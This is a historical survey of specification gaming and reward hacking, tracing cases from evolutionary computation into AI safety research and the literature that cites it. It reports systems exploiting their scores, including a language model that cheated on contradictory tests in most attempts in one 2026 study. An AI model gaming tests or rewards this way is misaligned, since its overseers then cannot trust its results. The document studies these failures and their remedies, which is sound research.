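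Most of Qiu and colleagues' results concern ability. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies did best with all seven models tested. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 60.5% of the puzzles when trained with evolution strategies, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each experiment but used the same settings for every evolution run, so the tuning didn't favour their own method. But a program can check a Countdown answer exactly, which leaves little to exploit, so the result provides almost no evidence about reward hacking.

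A later study by Immanuel Abdi, Akshat Gupta and colleagues, published in January 2026, tested for forgetting, a different kind of side effect. Models trained with evolution strategies came close to those trained with GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but they forgot much more of their earlier abilities, and their parameters changed far more. The results suggest that a model trained this way can earn a good score without visible cheating and still lose abilities that the score doesn't cover, though the study didn't measure reward hacking.

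## How the cases were recorded and who used them

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gave the first full account of Charles Ofria's digital organisms that played dead. Lehman and colleagues compiled the paper because researchers had mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth. A journal version followed in 2020.

### Thirty-two stories out of ninety

The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a coauthor. They sorted the stories into four categories:

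- Misspecified fitness functions. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ate every second item and ignored what it was.
- Unintended debugging. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by moving absurdly far away, because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the larger board.
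- Solutions that exceeded expectations. Digital organisms followed a trail whose end they could not sense, and one evolved a step counter that stopped it in exactly the right place.
- Convergence with biology. In Tom Ray's artificial world Tierra, parasites evolved that copied themselves by running their neighbours' code.

The stories appear under 27 headings, and nearly all the exploits are in the first two categories, which cover only 11 of them. Lehman and colleagues also wanted to convince biologists that digital evolution is real evolution and not "only a simulation", so they organised the collection around surprise. A reader who wants to prevent exploits has to look through the individual stories for ways to do it.

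The collection can't show how common exploits were. Suppose 1,000 researchers had each run 100 experiments. If every exploit had been submitted, 90 stories would mean about one exploit per 1,100 experiments. If only one in fifty had been submitted, there would have been 4,500 exploits, or one per 22 experiments. Judging from experience, Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common source of surprise. They suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often surprises happen.

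### In print but hard to find

Lehman and colleagues say the phenomenon is common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". They give three reasons for its absence. Surprise is subjective, so many scientists consider it out of place in a paper. The surprises usually had nothing to do with the research question or interfered with answering it. Papers also conventionally report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise.

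Some of these results were published in the 1980s and 1990s. Douglas Lenat described the heuristic that took credit for other discoveries in 1983. Karl Sims's 1994 paper explained the settling period and warned that evolving creatures would find bugs. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper centred on his circuit's odd dependence on unconnected cells, and Nick Jakobi wrote in 1997 about controllers that exploited simulated noise. Larry Yaeger's 1994 paper on the artificial world PolyWorld is the source for a species that lived by eating its own young, since giving birth used none of its members' energy.

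Reinforcement learning had early published cases too. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

These reports were scattered and had no common name. Sims mentioned falling creatures in a computer graphics paper to explain a step in his method, and someone searching for work on faulty objectives would have had little reason to read it. Some cases seem to have gone unpublished. The collection is the earliest written source given for William Punch's superimposed carbon atoms, and a class tournament was unlikely to lead to a paper.

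Researchers may also have discarded results worth publishing. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found digital organisms that kept producing a substance that helped their neighbours but lowered their own fitness, after most populations had stopped. He thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him about overlapping genes in nature. The genes for the substance overlapped with vital ones, so mutations could rarely remove them without serious harm to the organism.

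### What changed in the retelling

The 2018 collection is first-hand and is presented as fact-checked, but some contributors were recalling events from twenty years earlier. For example, Robert Feldt's aircraft story involves an overflow in the collection but an undefined number in his 2002 account. The difference affects how to prevent the exploit, because a limit on large forces won't necessarily catch an undefined one.

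Later summaries introduced more errors. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list, repeats the overflow version and gives Feldt's 1998 paper as the original source. It also says that GenProg "learns to delete" the files of correct answers, although deleting them gave no selective advantage, and it calls Lenat's heuristic a "game-playing agent". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described evolved circuits that sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them, but Paul Layzell's circuits had needed the oscilloscope as a path to ground.

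Most of these changes make the search seem cleverer than it was. The stories still largely support the point that automatic scores are easy to get wrong, but the changes make them less useful for diagnosis.

### From evolution to AI safety

Bostrom's book brought both Sussex circuits to readers interested in AI risk. Bostrom cited them while discussing the idea that a very capable AI would be safe if people used it only as a tool for finding solutions. Thompson's and Layzell's experiments showed that even a simple search can find a solution that works in a way its users never considered.

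*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in 2016. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided Bostrom's more extreme scenarios, but their one sentence on genetic algorithms cites the same two lines of work as he does, so they may have found them in his book. At least four of their 170 references concern evolutionary search. Besides the two in that sentence, they cite a chapter on optimising several objectives and, in connection with security, a paper that used evolution to make images that fool neural networks.

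In April 2018, about a month after the evolutionary collection first appeared, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list of cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She combined several existing lists, including Lehman's, and invited readers to submit more examples. The list began with 30 examples and grew by about 20 in less than two years. Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

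Evolution takes up a large part of the list. Of the first 52 entries in the copy, which run alphabetically from "Aircraft landing" to "Soccer", 21 come from evolution or artificial life. Twelve of the 52 cite the 2018 collection, and 14 have an original source from before 2013, when deep reinforcement learning began to take over.

Lehman's 2019 chapter, *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, mostly brought ideas from AI safety to evolutionary computation. It explained the five problems from Amodei and colleagues to evolutionary researchers, nearly all of whom, Lehman wrote, had encountered reward hacking. He noted that they had seen much less of the other problems because their simulated worlds were so bare. A robot in an empty maze, for example, has no vase to break. He suggested adding fragile objects and dangerous holes to standard test mazes so that researchers could study such accidents.

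Members of the two groups worked together on *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna et al., 2026). Its authors include Krakovna, Lehman and Jeff Clune, the last two of whom had helped organise the first collection. The paper presents 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. The paper mostly omits staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, and concentrates on behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else. The authors also opened a public repository for further stories.

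They give much the same reason for their project as Lehman and colleagues did in 2018. They write that machine learning researchers seldom document such cases formally and mainly share them as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. By then, deep learning researchers had had a name for the problem for ten years and a public list of cases for eight.

### Ten proposals from 2016

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten ways to prevent reward hacking and called them preliminary. The table compares each with earlier evolutionary work.

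| Proposal | Evolutionary precedent | What they cited |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions: the reward is itself an agent that looks for wrongly rewarded cases | Close: Danny Hillis's evolving tests (1990) | Generative adversarial networks |
| Model lookahead: penalise plans to tamper with the reward before the agent carries them out | None | Theory of self-modifying agents |
| Adversarial blinding: stop the agent from learning how its reward is produced | Partial: Jakobi randomised details that controllers might rely on (1997) | Domain-adversarial networks |
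| Careful engineering: testing, formal proof and isolation | Close: Lenat's protected code (1983) | A paper on containing advanced AI |
| Reward capping: limit the highest possible reward | Partial: tournament selection uses only the order of the scores | Nothing |
| Counterexample resistance: train a learned reward on inputs that fool it | Close: the art critic that Machado and colleagues retrained | Adversarial training |
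| Multiple rewards: combine several measures of the same goal | Close: Thompson's five chips | A chapter on optimising several objectives |
| Reward pretraining: learn the reward beforehand and then fix it | Close: networks trained on users' taste in the 1990s | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Variable indifference: optimise some things while leaving others alone | Partial: Ofria's filter | Nothing |
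| Trip wires: plant weaknesses and watch whether the agent uses them | None | Nothing |

Five of the ten have a close precedent and three a partial one. Some of these matches are debatable, and a precedent did not necessarily influence what came later. Programmers, for example, isolate untrusted code for many reasons unrelated to Lenat.

Only one proposal, the use of multiple rewards, came with a reference from evolutionary computation. The cited chapter is by Kalyanmoy Deb, who is best known for evolutionary methods that look for good compromises between conflicting goals, such as cost and weight. Amodei and colleagues wanted several measures of one goal, so that an agent would find it harder to fool them all. Thompson's tests on different chips would have been a closer match, since they measured the same ability under different conditions.

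Amodei and colleagues mention one drawback of reward pretraining, which is that a fixed reward can't keep learning and may therefore have other weaknesses. The older work would have provided a warning here, because Penousal Machado's team had already seen how quickly a search can find pictures that fool a fixed critic.

Nobody could have cited the precedent for variable indifference, though, because Ofria's failed attempts to keep selection from acting on replication speed were still unpublished in 2016. Those attempts are useful evidence of how hard such a separation can be.

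### What nine later works cite

Citations give a rough idea of whether the evolutionary record reached later researchers. The following count covers nine works from 2022 to 2026.

Only one of them, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022), cites an evolutionary experiment as a case of reward hacking. The paper defines a stand-in reward as hackable if a change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. Its introduction mentions the evolved radio alongside universities that reject their best applicants to look selective.

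Three others cite the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues:

- *MONA* (2025), on exploits that take several steps to carry out.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction. It says the problem is older than modern deep reinforcement learning, but the earliest work it cites on the subject is from 2016.
- *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), on a simulated cleaning robot.

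The remaining five cite none of the evolutionary cases. They are a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026); a test for language-model agents, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026); a defence for learned rewards, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026); a criminological study by Ozer and Nti, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026); and a paper by Ishibashi and colleagues on Vesper, NEC's evolutionary search with language models. The Vesper paper is the most surprising of the five because it cites MAP-Elites as a search method but cites Amodei and Skalse for exploits of the score.

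| Cited in connection with reward hacking | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 4 of 9 |
| Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | 4 of the other 8 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | 3 of 9 |
| An evolutionary experiment | 1 of 9 |

This is a small convenience sample, and most of the works are too recent to have had much influence. The count covers the passages that introduce or review reward hacking and, for the survey and the cleaning robot, entries in the reference list. It could therefore miss an evolutionary reference elsewhere. The count also excludes *AI Finds A Way*, which draws heavily on the 2018 collection, and work on coding agents such as *EvilGenie*, which cites GenProg's empty-list case.

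Six of the eight works that don't cite an evolutionary case cite at least one of the three publications in the table, all three of which lead to the evolutionary examples. Most readers could therefore find the older experiments by following a citation or two, but they would have to go looking for them.

### Lost, used as illustration, or not worth keeping

Some of the knowledge may have been lost because people only talked about it. This fits Ofria's filter and probably many stories that nobody submitted in 2018, but not the most useful remedies. Hillis's evolving tests, Jakobi's minimal simulations and the evolution control of Yaochu Jin and colleagues were all in print by 2002, as the main subject of papers by people who wanted others to use these methods. If the lack of a written record had been the main obstacle, citations should also have become common after 2018. But none of the passages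 counted cites the collection, although eight of the nine works in the sample date from 2025 or 2026.

There is better evidence that researchers knew the stories but used them as illustrations. Bostrom, Amodei and Skalse all used the evolved radio to show that a problem exists, and none discussed what Layzell had done about it. A forum post, *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, shared the 2018 collection and highlighted a few favourites. A 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois refers students to "an entertaining list", apparently Krakovna's.

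The layout of that list encourages this use. It has columns for a title, a description, a video, the authors and the sources, but none for what the researchers changed or whether the change worked. The entry on poisonous mushrooms explains that the networks exploited the alternating order, but omits that the researchers easily solved the problem by shuffling the items, which the 2018 account includes.

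Krakovna concentrated on the failures because people who hear a single example, she wrote, often reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and this is harder to believe after fifty examples. She also used the list in research, to help distinguish badly designed rewards from badly implemented ones. In one of her examples, the video game *Q\*bert* had a reasonable rule for awarding points but a faulty implementation, and an evolved player earned nearly a million points by triggering a bug that made the platforms blink.

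Later researchers occasionally adopted a method, not just an anecdote. Paul Christiano's work on learning from human preferences followed an approach that Marc Schoenauer had helped develop, and Rainbow Teaming is built on MAP-Elites.

The third explanation is that little was worth carrying over, because most fixes were easy and applied to one experiment. The minimum size of Nick Cheney's soft robots, for example, is not useful for training a language model. Lehman's chapter supports this explanation, since in simulation the usual patching and rerunning required little beyond time and effort.

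Amodei and colleagues rejected a similar argument in 2016. They thought that the cases had common causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, and that researchers should work on those causes. If each bad objective were just one designer's mistake, they wrote, the remedy would be to choose a better objective in each case, and machine learning would have no general problem to study. The evolutionary record partly supports their view, since scoring candidates under varied conditions helped with circuits, robots and digital organisms.

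Later researchers also reinvented several of the more general remedies. This suggests that the remedies were worth knowing, but it may equally mean that researchers lost little by not knowing them. PAIRED apparently introduced a third population independently of earlier work by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack. It is hard to say whether the older papers would have saved any time, because PAIRED's later trouble with collusion took a form that those papers hadn't described in detail.

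Some simple fixes for language models also have no evolutionary counterpart, because they rely on instructions, which genetic programming can't follow. Ozer and Nti gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, while two Claude models never did. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and the seven models they tried didn't cheat in any of 280 attempts.

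The second explanation seems to account for most of what happened to the stories, and the third for most of the individual patches. Neither fully explains why researchers had to work out general methods such as evolution control again. The simplest reason may be that the people who needed these methods read different journals and used different terms, so a search for "reward" would not have found work on "approximate fitness functions".

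### Lehman's case for human involvement

After reviewing the five safety problems, Lehman concluded that interactive evolution might be the most widely useful approach, since some form of it could help with nearly all of them. He argued that many of the problems arise because people use their judgement only beforehand, when they design the fitness function and the rest of the setup. In interactive evolution, they can also intervene while the search is running.

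Lehman thought that choosing parents might not be enough, since a person may have to stop a robot in the middle of an action to prevent accidents during learning. He suggested the video game NERO as a source of ideas, because its players can change the robots' surroundings and parts of the fitness function during training.

Christiano's work on human preferences had already brought part of this idea into deep reinforcement learning. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object also shows a limit of the approach, because people who intervene during training can correct only what they notice.

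The other limit is that people get tired. Lehman proposed spreading the work over many people or training surrogate models to predict their choices. Surrogate models save more human time, but they also give the search a learned score to exploit.
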